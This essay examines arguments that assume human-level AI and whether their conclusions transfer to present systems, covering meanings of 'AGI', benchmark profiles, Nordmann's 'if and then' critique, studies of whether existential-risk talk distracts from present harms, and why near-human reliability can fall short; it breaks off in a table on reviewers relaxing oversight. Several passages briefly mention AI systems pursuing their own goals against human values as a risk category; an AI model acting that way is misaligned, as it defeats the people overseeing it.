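# Arguments that assume human-level AI and what they show about present systems

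## What it means to assume human-level AI

Many arguments about artificial intelligence consider what would follow if a machine could do what people can do. Philosophers use them to ask whether a machine could have moral standing, economists to ask what would happen to wages, and legal scholars to ask whether a machine could decide a case. Because the machine is an assumption, the reasoning can hold even if nobody has built one. Difficulties start when someone applies the conclusion to a product that people can buy now.

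The sentence "If a machine could translate contracts as well as a professional translator, then law firms would stop paying translators" is a conditional. The clause after "if" is its antecedent, and the clause after "then" is its consequent. The conditional asserts only a link between the two, so it can be true even when no machine translates contracts well. Inferring the consequent requires a further premise, that the antecedent is true, and only evidence about particular systems can establish that. A false antecedent doesn't make the consequent false, since firms might stop paying translators for another reason, such as clients accepting rough translations.

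The argument in the example depends on smaller steps. A law firm that lets its translators go is relying on the machine to keep an ambiguous clause ambiguous and to flag a legal term that has no equivalent in the other language. These steps are ability premises, which are true only if the system can do a particular thing to a particular standard. Other steps, such as the premise that law firms like to save money, don't depend on what the system can do. The human-level assumption is the supposition that an AI system matches people at a stated range of tasks. Transfer means applying a conclusion reached under that assumption to a system that exists now. Whether a transfer succeeds depends on which ability premises the conclusion needs and which of them the existing system meets.

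### Four meanings of "human-level"

The range of tasks needs stating because "human-level" has at least four meanings, and writers slide between them.

The oldest measure of human-level AI is conversation. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed an "imitation game" in which a machine tries to pass as a person in a text exchange. By that measure, machines reached the human level some time ago. Johnson, writing for the University of California, reported on a March 2025 experiment with GPT-4.5, a language model (a program that learns from text to predict what comes next). Judges took it for the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the actual humans.

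*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) starts from a broader meaning, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can do. Economists' arguments often require a machine that does every job better and more cheaply than a person. OpenAI's definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) is milder, and requires a system to outperform people at most economically valuable work. Some people mean a mind like ours, with understanding and perhaps experience behind the behaviour. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, the Google executive Blaise Agüera y Arcas complains that many who now say "AGI" mean superhuman intelligence, or are asking whether the thing is conscious or has a soul.

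GPT-4.5 shows that a model can pass as human in conversation without having the rest of a person's cognitive abilities. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions, came out in March 2026, when leading models were a year newer than GPT-4.5. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best verified score at launch was 0.51%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people can solve every game.

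A system that can do almost every cognitive task may still be unable to take over people's jobs. If it prepares tax returns as well as an accountant but costs more to run than the accountant charges, it won't replace the accountant, and a system that works only in text is unlikely to replace a plumber. A machine that did every job better and more cheaply than people could still fail the Turing test by truthfully answering that it is a machine. A faithful simulation of a six-year-old's brain, if anyone could make one, might well have a mind like ours but would be unable to do a lawyer's work.

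Evidence that AI is human-level in one sense therefore cannot support a conclusion that depends on another sense. An argument about wages requires AI that does competent work cheaply, and an argument that machines deserve moral consideration probably requires that they have minds. A 73% result in a conversation test doesn't establish either of these.

### Level and generality

The phrase also combines two measurements, how well a system performs and how many tasks it can perform. Musser gives the usual contrast between a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models, which were barely articulate but general because a user could put almost any request to them. Agüera y Arcas accordingly dates AGI to when machines began to use language, well before they used it impressively. Ben Goertzel, an early champion of AGI research, calls the human level "an arbitrary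 point".

An average score combines a system's level of ability with its generality, so it can hide whether the system satisfies an argument's premise about ability. A system that matches people at nine tasks in ten and fails completely at the tenth could have the same average as one that falls a little short at all ten, but the two would satisfy quite different premises.

Psychologists use "general" in a third way, which helps check how much an average score leaves out. Since 1904 they have used "general intelligence" for the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) applied the idea to 39 language models, with 14 benchmarks (standard test sets) as the tests. The method computes the correlations between benchmarks, then the share of the variation between models that a single underlying factor can account for.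 Formally, this share is the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix divided by the sum of its eigenvalues. With four benchmarks, it would be 100% if scores were perfectly correlated and 25% if they were uncorrelated.

Krakauer found a share of 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024. The share was 64% among models released from September 2024 onward, when models that reason at length before answering arrived. For people, the usual figure is 40% to 60%. The later group contains only four models with complete scores, too few for a statistical test, so the drop is only suggestive. If the drop is real, a single number describes the later models less well than it described the earlier ones.

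### Whether the antecedent is already true

For most of the history of these arguments, everyone agreed that human-level AI did not exist. In February 2026, Chen and colleagues, two of them philosophers, argued in *Nature* that language models had already reached human level.

They argue that the concept of general intelligence is useful, even though any exact threshold would be arbitrary, because people clearly have it and a pocket calculator clearly does not. We judge whether other people have it by what they say and the problems they solve, without looking inside their heads, and fairness requires judging machines the same way. Johnson lays out the evidence in three tiers. The lowest is ordinary literacy and conversation, the the middle is expert performance, such as winning olympiad gold medals and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields, and the highest is revolutionary scientific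 discovery. The argument is that leading models meet the lower two tiers, and that nobody can fairly demand the highest of a machine because hardly any human meets it.

Much of the article argues that human-level intelligence does not require several things critics would like to add. Models do not form their own goals, but an intelligent system need not do so if the Oracle of Delphi counts as one, pictured as a source of accurate answers that speaks only when asked. Models also lack bodies, but Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not diminish his intelligence. People with false memories state falsehoods with confidence, as models do. Models need far more data than a child does, but this does not lower the ability they reach, just as a chess master who took ten years to reach a given strength plays as well as one who took one year.

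The philosopher Tim Maudlin argued in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* that behaviour cannot define intelligence. A look-up table that held a suitable reply to every possible input could do any task that runs through a keyboard, yet it would have no intelligence. Maudlin grants that we infer other people's intelligence from their behaviour, but says that our evidence includes the knowledge that they have human brains. Similarly, a shopper can normally recognise fruit in a grocery at a glance, but not after learning that someone has been stocking the shelves with convincing imitations. Such a table would be bigger than the visible universe, but Maudlin thinks this is irrelevant because the example makes a point about concepts.

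The look-up table seems to me decisive against behaviour as a definition of having a mind.

Maudlin's objection doesn't affect arguments whose premises about ability concern only outputs. A law firm that owned a table with a correct translation of every possible contract would still let its translators go. The objection defeats any claim by the *Nature* article to have found a mind like ours, but the claim that models can do almost all cognitive tasks depends on the test results.

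Vannacci (2026) makes a related objection in *AI and the human mind*, arguing that intelligence is the only explanation we have for a person's intelligent behaviour, whereas a language model's statistical training is enough to explain its behaviour. On this view, establishing AGI would require finding behaviour that the known mechanism cannot explain. That standard seems too strict, because people would also fail it once neuroscientists finished explaining the brain. The objection may also overestimate how well anyone understands the mechanism. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the *Nature* article, says of the models that "we do not understand why we were successful".

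Daniel Story's reply, also on Daily Nous, gives a stronger reason not to use the *Nature* article as a premise in other arguments. The article defines AGI by what human beings can do, which is already an anthropocentric standard. Yet when critics point out that some human cognitive tasks involve moving a body through the world, it dismisses this requirement as an anthropocentric bias. A disembodied alien that communicates by radio might be highly intelligent and still not have AGI as the article defines it. *Turing cycles* (2026) likewise objects that the article slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI". An economist who supposes a machine able to do all human tasks therefore can't cite the article to show that the machine exists, because the article doesn't require the machine to do tasks that need hands.

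Seven months later, company executives made the same claim. OpenAI released a model named GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, closed the launch with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, reads this as a claim about history, like dating the start of the smartphone era, and not as the report of a measurement. Within days Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). He had already said so once that year on different grounds, citing the popularity of AI agents (TechSpot, *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*). Huang was not a neutral judge, since Nvidia's chips trained Astra.

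Neither Brockman nor Huang named a definition or a test. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) tried to supply some by comparing Astra's published results with tests that researchers have proposed over the decades. The only evidence it had for Turing's game and the Lovelace Test (which requires a machine to originate something its designers cannot account for) came from earlier GPT models. Its list also includes Nilsson's Employment Test, which concerns paid jobs, and ten tasks from Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who would take eight successes as strong evidence of generality. Nobody had tested Astra directly on several of the proposed dimensions. The society also warned against combining the achievements of different systems. For example, OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, announced the same week, came from a stronger internal model.

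The claim "AGI has arrived" cannot serve as a premise in any particular argument unless it comes with a definition of AGI. For example, someone who wants to know whether law firms will drop their translators cannot infer from the undefined claim how well AI translates contracts.

### Ability profiles

A more useful description is an ability profile, which lists how well a system performs on each task. AGI Society collected enough figures to sketch one for GPT-6 Astra as of September 2026.

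| Test | Kind of task | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics problems | 97.6% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Games without instructions | 62.7% or 99.9% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Using a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Work as an agent | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Work at a command line | 57.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert academic questions | 57.2% |
| AutomationBench | Multi-step workflows | 41.4% |

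The percentages do not share a scale, so the table does not show that Astra is twice as good at mathematics as at workflows. We also cannot tell whether a score of 72.6% is above or below human level until someone gives people the same tasks. For computer use, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* compares the model only with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 65.7% and took roughly 75 minutes per task, compared with roughly 40 for Astra. A profile should also list missing results. OpenAI published no result for Astra on GDPval, its own test of paid professional work. According to an October 2026 report by EconoTimes, this omission leaves open whether the model meets the company's economic definition of AGI.

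Each game in ARC-AGI-3 presents a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a set of permitted moves, and the player has to discover the rules and the goal. The score compares the player's number of moves with that of people seeing the game for the first time, and 100% means finishing every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline. The test has two entries because ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, ran Astra in two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that determines which tools it can use and what information it keeps between steps. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and keeps only the notes the model writes down. It scored 99.9% in a second harness, which preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next, and that run cost less ($18,817 against $26,098).

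In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) noted that the widely repeated comparison of 99.9% for Astra with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol compares scores from different harnesses, since Sol's came from the standard one. But the title goes too far, because the score depends on both the model and the harness. When OpenAI gave Sol the same kind of memory in July, its score only tripled, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), and three times Sol's score is still far below Astra's. Yet Zeng and colleagues got Sol to 95% on the public games with a more elaborate harness that makes the model write each game's rules as a program and test them.

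In February, a commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* asked what the "it" is when people ask whether it is intelligent. That becomes a practical question when choosing between the two scores. The standard harness is fairer for ranking companies' models against one another, but arguably less fair for comparing a model with people, because a person playing the game remembers what they were thinking a move ago. Anyone transferring a conclusion should use the score for the set-up that will be in use.

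Scores have changed with newer models, but the gap remains. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reported that as of early December, GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, had scored 70.3% in the standard harness and 100% with its reasoning preserved, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon had scored 49.8% and 97.5%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score in the standard harness, 81.2%. ARC Prize warns against treating a perfect score as proof of AGI, and Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, expected trouble with open-ended real-world tasks, where answers are harder to check than in a game. Users complained of failures in GPT-6.2 Astra in November, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026).

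These figures would be of little use to the law firm in the example. None of them measures whether a model keeps an ambiguous clause ambiguous or flags a legal term that has no equivalent in the other language, so the profile still has no entry for those ability premises.

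## How a hypothetical turns into a claim about the present

When nobody has measured the abilities an argument needs, a writer can easily start to treat them as given. In *If and Then*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007) described how this can happen within a single sentence. He was writing about nanotechnology and human enhancement, which at the time attracted forecasts of immortality and of machines controlled by thought, but one of his examples concerns AI.

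### The "if and then" sentence

Nordmann describes an "if and then" sentence as one that starts with a technology that might one day exist and ends with a consequence that needs attention now. By the end of the sentence, the writer is treating a remote possibility as inevitable. Nordmann calls this "foreshortening the conditional".

Nordmann's main example is immortality. He accepts that if people ever became able to conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding immortality amounted to murder. In the foreshortened version, anyone who doubts that research can bring immortality within a relevant period is complicit in murder. This version drops the condition that people can conquer ageing, although nobody has shown that they can. It also asserts complicity in murder, whereas the original sentence said only that people would have to ask about murder. Nordmann's foreshortened version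 may be harsher than anything the enthusiasts believed. He quotes the anti-ageing campaigner Aubrey de Grey as saying that preventing a death by defeating ageing is no different from preventing it with medicine.

The AI example, which Nordmann attributes to the futurologist Ian Pearson and many others, is the claim that if advances in AI give machines more and more agency, we need to change the criminal law so that courts can hold machines responsible. This puts the agency in the future but the need to change the law in the present. A legislator who accepted the claim would still have to find out how much agency machines have now, and whether a new code would take so long to draft that work must begin early.

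Nordmann contrasts these sentences with the claim that if current warming trends continue, the Netherlands will be under water within a few decades. This claim has the same grammatical form and an equally dramatic ending, but people responded differently. They asked whether the trend was real and whether anyone could stop it, and nobody devised an ethics for life under water. Their questions were about the "if" clause, and present evidence could help answer them. For the criminal code, the matching questions would be what machines can do today and what would have to change before punishing one made sense. Some writers on policy similarly want regulators to ask first whether a system works.

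### Three slips

Even if a consequence would follow from a hypothesis about the technology, we can't conclude anything about that consequence until someone establishes the hypothesis.

The simplest mistake is to drop the "if" part of the argument. Suppose a city council hears that if driverless cars become as safe as careful drivers in all weathers, commuters will no longer need car parks at stations. If the council then cancels a car park, it has acted on the conclusion without any evidence that driverless cars will become that safe.

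Trend lines encourage the slip from a hypothetical to a claim about the present. Nordmann quotes the draft minutes of a 2006 workshop on brain–computer interfaces, which let paralysed patients spell out words on a screen by concentrating. The spelling rate had risen from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40, or about five letters a minute. The draft noted that similar progress might bring the devices close to the speed of natural speech by 2020. It neither endorsed nor questioned the assumption that progress would continue, but Nordmann thinks that readers used to exponential growth in computing take "if present trends continue" as an assurance that they will.

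Another slip is to change the meaning of H midway. A firm reasons that if an AI system can do an accountant's job, the firm can close its accounts department. A vendor then shows that its system passes the accountancy exams. The conclusion follows only if any system that passes the exams can also do the job. If H₁ is doing the job, H₂ is passing the exams and C is the conclusion, then "if H₁ then C" and H₂ yield C only if we add "if H₂ then H₁". This slip is harder to notice because someone has offered evidence, and there are many chances to make it because "human-level" has several meanings.

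The third slip is to infer that C is false because H is false, which logicians call denying the antecedent. For example, someone might argue that if a superintelligent machine turned against humanity, AI would cause mass deaths, but no such machine exists, so AI cannot cause mass deaths. The conclusion doesn't follow, because AI could cause mass deaths in other ways. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes AI systems that pursue their own goals from people who misuse AI. It cites work showing that a system designed to find medicines, which was nowhere close to superintelligent, could easily generate thousands of potential chemical weapons instead.

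Critics of hype are especially prone to the third slip. After showing that a scenario is far-fetched, they may dismiss every worry attached to it.

It is possible to avoid these slips and still act before H is certain. A government can sensibly raise its dikes against a flood that is unlikely in any given year, but it must base that decision on estimates of how likely the flood is, how much damage it would do and how long the dikes take to build. Each estimate needs separate support, because the sentence "if the sea rises, the land will flood" supports none of them.

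### Credulity

Nordmann complains that ethical debates starting from if-and-then sentences depend on credulity, use up scarce ethical attention, and raise unintelligible questions. A reply to one of these complaints need not answer the others.

As an example of credulity, Nordmann cites a 2006 *Guardian* article that predicted routine memory enhancement and brain implants within 30 years. The article defended this forecast as the most conservative of a range of scenarios, but a forecast isn't likely just because others are wilder. He also accuses enthusiasts of confusing what the laws of nature permit with what engineers can build, and of making sceptics prove that a technology will not arrive.

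Nordmann directs his argument about the burden of proof at the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In 2006, Bostrom wrote that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI made a big assumption that could well be false, so people should consider the possibility of intelligent machines within 50 years. Nordmann read him as inferring equal probability from uncertainty, and called the prospect "something that remains incredible". This reading seems unfair to me, because someone can think it unwarranted to confidently deny that an event will happen and still consider it fairly unlikely.

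The word "incredible" is also outdated. Nineteen years later, Chen and colleagues argued in *Nature* that language models had already reached human level. Other philosophers dispute that, but human-level AI by 2050 is no longer a fringe idea. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) traces earlier swings in opinion through slogans, from "AI is impossible" in 1972 to "AI may kill us all" in 2014, and raises the question of how much of the ethics of AI is about an imagined technology.

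This only partly undermines Nordmann's complaint. A prediction can come true even if the people who made it had poor evidence, and Nordmann's advice to seek better information about current research was good in 2007. But "incredible" fails as a test of which questions ethicists may study, because it would have excluded human-level AI when there were still almost two decades left to think about it.

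### Unintelligible questions

Nordmann's complaint about intelligibility is that we cannot imagine ourselves as something other than we are. He says we have no vantage point from which to judge whether humanity would be better off if more people were like Gandhi or Martin Luther King, and he wonders whether a crowd of such people would start beating each other up. He thinks people who debate enhancement avoid this difficulty by treating a person as a technical system with separate traits, such as memory or lifespan, that engineers could improve one at a time, and so lose sight of the life in which those traits matter.

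In reply to the critics, the philosopher Armin Grunwald says he thinks speculation has a place in reflection on future technologies if people examine what anyone knows about the assumed future and don't present the result as applied ethics. He calls this explorative philosophy. Someone might ask, for instance, what the wish for a perfect memory shows about how people now picture a good life, and that question makes sense even if nobody ever builds a memory device.

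Nordmann would probably accept much of this. He has no objection to Descartes's evil demon, because philosophers learn from such scenarios without believing them. A legal scholar can likewise assume that an AI judge works perfectly and see what objections remain. In *Responsibility through Anticipation?*, Urueña (2022) separates prediction from three other uses of the future: planning strategically, exploring possibilities, and examining the assumptions behind people's visions. He argues that Nordmann's criticisms depend on too narrow an idea of anticipation, as knowledge of what may come.

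Exploring an idealised technology can lead to practical recommendations, because some problems will arise in nearly every version of a technology, as Brey (2012) points out in *Anticipatory Ethics for Emerging Technologies*. People knew early on that nuclear power would produce radioactive waste however engineers developed it, so they could start planning for the waste before anyone had chosen a reactor design. An opinion piece published by the Oxford Martin School is therefore too strict in holding that idealised technologies can generate only theoretical knowledge.

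The complaint about intelligibility applies to only some AI hypotheticals. Many of them concern tasks, and a lawyer who knows what a good translation of a contract looks like can suppose a machine that produces one. The complaint is stronger when someone supposes a mind very unlike ours and asks what would be good for it.

### Scarce attention

Nordmann also complains that ethical concern is a scarce resource, which people should not squander on implausible futures. While ethicists debated machines that could read thoughts, doctors were already using deep-brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes affect a patient's movement and mood. *The Algorithmic Blind Spot* (2026) makes the same complaint about AI, arguing that fascination with the rights of future conscious machines draws moral concern away from people whom existing algorithms harm.

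*Ethics Readiness of Technology* (de Jong, 2025) discusses several defenders of anticipation, including Rebecca Roache, who replied to Nordmann in 2008. She argued that the concern about speculation is a distraction, and that ethicists should work on whatever protects or produces the most value. Restricting them to current or likely issues would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance. It would also ignore ordinary cost–benefit reasoning, which can favour preparing for a very unlikely outcome if the outcome is bad enough.

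The expected loss from a risk is its probability multiplied by the size of the loss. A 1% chance of losing 10,000 lives has an expected loss of 100 lives, which is more than a certain loss of 50. Price (2024) applies this to AI in *Big bang, low bar*, arguing that the bigger the possible disaster, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He compares AI with commercial aviation, which has about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one per 10 million flights. He suggests this rate as a very crude upper bound on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the human species.

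De Jong raises the difficulty that nobody may know the probability of an outcome when a technology is new. Price replies that people who manage risks routinely work with rough expert judgments, and that the probabilities experts have given for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

Defenders of speculation had said that raising an irrelevant concern is less harmful than being caught unprepared. *Mind the gap revisited* (Nordmann and Rip, 2009) makes a different objection, which is that this leaves out the other ethical work the same people could have done. I think this is the better objection. Roache is right that likelihood alone cannot set priorities, but the size of the danger cannot set them alone either. A large expected loss shows that a problem matters, but it doesn't show that another month of an ethicist's time would reduce the loss. A month spent on deep-brain stimulation might change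 what a hospital tells its patients.

### Does talk of future AI distract people?

The claim that attention to future AI draws attention away from present harms is partly testable. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested it in three online experiments with 10,800 members of the public. They registered their hypotheses in advance. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 participants in the United States. The second, in May, had 1,500 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain, and the third, in June, had 4,800 in the United States. Participants came from the survey platform Prolific, in samples balanced for gender and ideology.

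The researchers divided participants into four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with short lead texts, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. The control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

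The table gives the estimated effect of reading the existential-risk headlines, in points on the rating scale. A dash means the article reports no estimate.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
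| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the two effects in the top row and the +0.18 effect remained statistically significant after correction for multiple hypothesis tests. The headlines therefore made people think AI was more capable of causing catastrophe, but did not consistently change how they saw present harms. Participants in the third study also thought that immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, and that AI was more capable of causing the immediate harms.

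The one sign of distraction is the drop of 0.42 in the second study, which narrowly missed significance after correction (p = 0.051). The larger third study did not reproduce it. Its estimate and p-value imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a drop that large among its American participants. The third study had no British participants, so the drop could still be confined to Britain. The article's title makes a stronger claim than its results section, which reports no "consistent evidence" of distraction. In a press release from the University of Zurich, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

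The experiments are weak evidence about scarce attention in Nordmann's sense. Participants can rate every risk highly, but an ethicist who spends a year on machine consciousness cannot spend that year on biased hiring software. The first two experiments also asked participants to rank outcomes, which forces a choice, but the article's main test of distraction uses the ratings. Five headlines are also very little exposure compared with years of news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly accepts the result as evidence about individuals but leaves open what it implies for funding, expertise and regulators' agendas.

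There is more direct evidence for legislators. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) analysed reports from 18 AI committees set up by American states. Discrimination and toxic content appeared as risks in 61% of the reports, and misinformation in 44%. None of the reports discussed AI pursuing its own goals or coming into conflict with human values, so fear of rogue AI can hardly have displaced discussion of present harms. Enthusiasm for AI is more likely to have done so, since the committees discussed benefits in more depth than risks and mentioned no risks at all in agriculture.

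Swoboda and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from individual cases. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. They concede that Britain's AI Safety Summit emphasised existential risk. These are only a few examples, and one of the researchers, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023. The state reports are better evidence because Migineishvili and colleagues included every one they found.

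There is less evidence about ethicists. Nordmann and Rip said that most nanoethics was too futuristic and mentioned more than 100 papers and reports in the field, but they did not count how many of these were too futuristic. For AI, Migineishvili and colleagues compared the state reports with a database drawn from 65 research documents that classify AI risks. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 70% of the research documents, while AI pursuing its own goals or conflicting with human values appeared in 48%. By that count, researchers had not forgotten present harms, although the count does not measure how much of each document discusses them.

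## Why nearly human-level ability may not be enough

Someone who applies a conclusion about human-level AI to an existing product may argue that the product falls only slightly short of the assumption, so the conclusion should hold only slightly less well. By this reasoning, if a perfect translation system would save a law firm a million dollars a year, one that gets 98% of clauses right should save it about $980,000.

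Such reasoning is sometimes sound. Suppose an archive uses AI to transcribe old letters so that historians can search them for names. If the system reads 95% of names correctly, a search finds about 95% of the places where a name occurs. At 99%, it finds about 99%, because each mistake hides only one passage.

Let V(a) be the value of a system with ability a, where a = 1 is the ability that the argument assumes. If any loss of ability reduces value by at most L times that loss, V(a) is at most L × (1 − a) below V(1). For the archive, L is about 1, so a small shortfall in ability causes only a small loss of value. L is larger for the law firm, because one mistranslated liability clause could cost more than the system saves in a year. The "close enough" reply is weak when L is large. If V sometimes falls as ability rises, a system closer to the assumed ability can even be worth less.

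### Abstraction and idealization

Every hypothetical leaves things out, and that alone is no reason to distrust it. The philosopher Onora O'Neill distinguished abstraction, which leaves something out, from idealization, which assumes something false. Critics thought that theories of justice failed poor women because the theories were too abstract. In *Justice, Gender and International Boundaries*, O'Neill (1989) replied that abstract reasoning makes no claim that depends on the details it omits. Idealized reasoning does depend on people or things having certain features, and where they lack those features, "the reasoning simply does not apply".

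One of O'Neill's examples is John Rawls's theory of justice, which asks what principles people would choose if they did not know their own wealth, talents or social position. This is mostly abstraction, since the imagined choosers know less than real people do. But Rawls needed them to care about later generations, so he suggested thinking of them as heads of families, and he assumed that some form of family would be just. O'Neill objects that this assumes one family member can fairly represent the others, which obscures the question of whether families treat women justly.

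An argument about contract translation is abstract if it doesn't mention which company built the system, and its conclusion then applies to any company's system. It is idealized if it assumes the system never misses an ambiguous clause.

O'Neill's verdict seems too strict for idealizations that are nearly true. A student who ignores air resistance can calculate quite accurately how long a stone takes to fall from a table, but the same calculation is useless for a feather. Both calculations make the same false assumption, but the answer depends on it much more for the feather.

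### Long tasks

Suppose a task has 100 steps, a system gets each step right 99% of the time, errors are independent, and a single error ruins the result. The chance of success is then 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 99.9% per step it is about 90%, so an improvement of less than one percentage point per step raises the chance of success by more than 50 points.

Here V(a) = a¹⁰⁰, which has a slope of 100 at a = 1, so L is 100 and the guarantee is almost useless. Task length matters as much as reliability. Over 1,000 steps, a system that is right 99.9% of the time again has a 37% chance of success. Wages can be similarly sensitive to the last task that machines cannot do.

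Error correction makes a system more likely to finish a long task. If the system succeeds at each step with probability p and repairs a share c of its own errors before they do any damage, the chance of finishing n steps without a lasting error is [1 − (1 − p)(1 − c)]ⁿ. A system that is 99% reliable at each step and repairs 90% of its errors therefore finishes 100 steps 90% of the time, because its rate of lasting errors falls from 1% to 0.1% per step. If it repairs only half of its errors, it finishes 61% of the time. But a system that misreads a clause may misread it again when checking, and it can't undo a mistaken email that a client has already opened.

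Real errors are not independent either. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes how an AI agent can retain a mistake and reuse it, and how one error can cause several later ones. This makes failed runs worse and harder to repair, but it doesn't affect the chance of a flawless run, which depends only on how often the agent errs when it has made no earlier mistakes. It also makes p harder to measure. If the 99% is an average over all steps, including those that follow an earlier mistake, the errors will be concentrated in fewer runs, and 37% will be too low an estimate of the chance of a flawless run.

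The same paper cites READY, a study of how much human review different systems need. Two systems differed in accuracy by only 0.3 points, but to reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. A buyer who treated the two as practically equal could pay for about a third more review.

### The theorem of the second best

The "close enough" reply also assumes that a system which meets more of the ideal conditions is better than one which meets fewer. The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in 1956 that this is not true in general. Economic models often describe the best possible outcome by a list of conditions, for example that every price equals the cost of producing one more unit. According to their theorem of the second best, if one condition cannot be met, meeting the others is in general no longer desirable.

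Suppose a monopolist's factory pollutes a river. The monopolist charges too much and so produces less than a competitive industry would. Breaking up the monopoly would lower the price to the model's ideal level. But if nobody can tax or limit the pollution, the extra production might do more harm than the lower price does good.

The theorem matters because the conditions interact. A car that drives itself perfectly in all weather doesn't need a steering wheel. But if a car still needs a driver in snow, removing the wheel makes it dangerous, even though it also makes it more like the perfect car. Better brakes are an improvement however well the car steers. *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* separates the theorem's mathematics from its economic interpretation and extends the theorem to choices between abstract moral principles. It also argues that the theorem's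 implications within any one field are more specific than people usually think. Partial progress towards an ideal may well be an improvement, but someone has to check how the missing condition interacts with the others.

A related problem arises when people try to make algorithms fair. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (Fazelpour and Lipton, 2020) begins with a debate in political philosophy between ideal and non-ideal theory. Ideal theorists describe a perfectly just world and use it as a target and as a standard for judging the real one. In the simplest application, any policy that narrows the gap between the two worlds counts as progress. Non-ideal theorists start from an actual complaint, look for its causes, and ask who is responsible for fixing it. They still use ideals, but they treat them as hypotheses about what might help and revise them if the remedy fails.

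Fazelpour and Lipton argue that most work on algorithmic fairness is ideal theory on a small scale. Researchers choose an equality they would expect in a fair world, such as equal admission rates for men and women, write it as a formula, and adjust the algorithm to satisfy it. Equality by itself can be a poor guide, since a judge who denies parole to every defendant treats them all alike but wrongs many of them.

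The clearest example from Lipton and others is graduate admissions in computer science. Some algorithms must ignore applicants' gender and also produce equal outcomes for men and women, both of which seem like features of a fair world. When Lipton and others tried such an algorithm on real admissions data, it used applicants' subfields as a substitute for gender. It favoured people in subfields that more women had chosen, such as human–computer interaction, and penalised people in male-dominated ones such as machine learning, including the women there, even though such subfields most needed more women.

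Fazelpour and Lipton use the same approach to reinterpret theorems that some readers take to mean fairness is impossible. The theorems show that several statistical measures of fairness generally cannot all be satisfied at once. Fazelpour and Lipton point out that whoever runs the algorithm controls only its predictions, not the history that produced the applicants' grades or the past decisions in the data. One decision-maker therefore cannot achieve the ideal in every respect, and closing one gap may widen another.

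Becoming more like a human expert in some ways can likewise make an AI system riskier to use. People expect experts to write fluently, but *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reports that users mistake a fluent style, or the presence of citations, for a sign of accuracy. If a system becomes more fluent without becoming more accurate, readers have less warning that it may be wrong.

### Better systems and less careful reviewers

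In a second illustration, a firm has a person check everything its AI system produces. At first the system makes errors in 20% of cases, and an alert reviewer catches 95% of them. The system then improves, the reviewer relaxes, and eventually the system is so good that the firm drops the review.

| System's error rate | Share of errors the reviewer catches | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
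| 20% | 95% | 1% of cases |
| 2% | 40% | 1.2% of cases |
| 0.1% | No review | 0.1% of cases |

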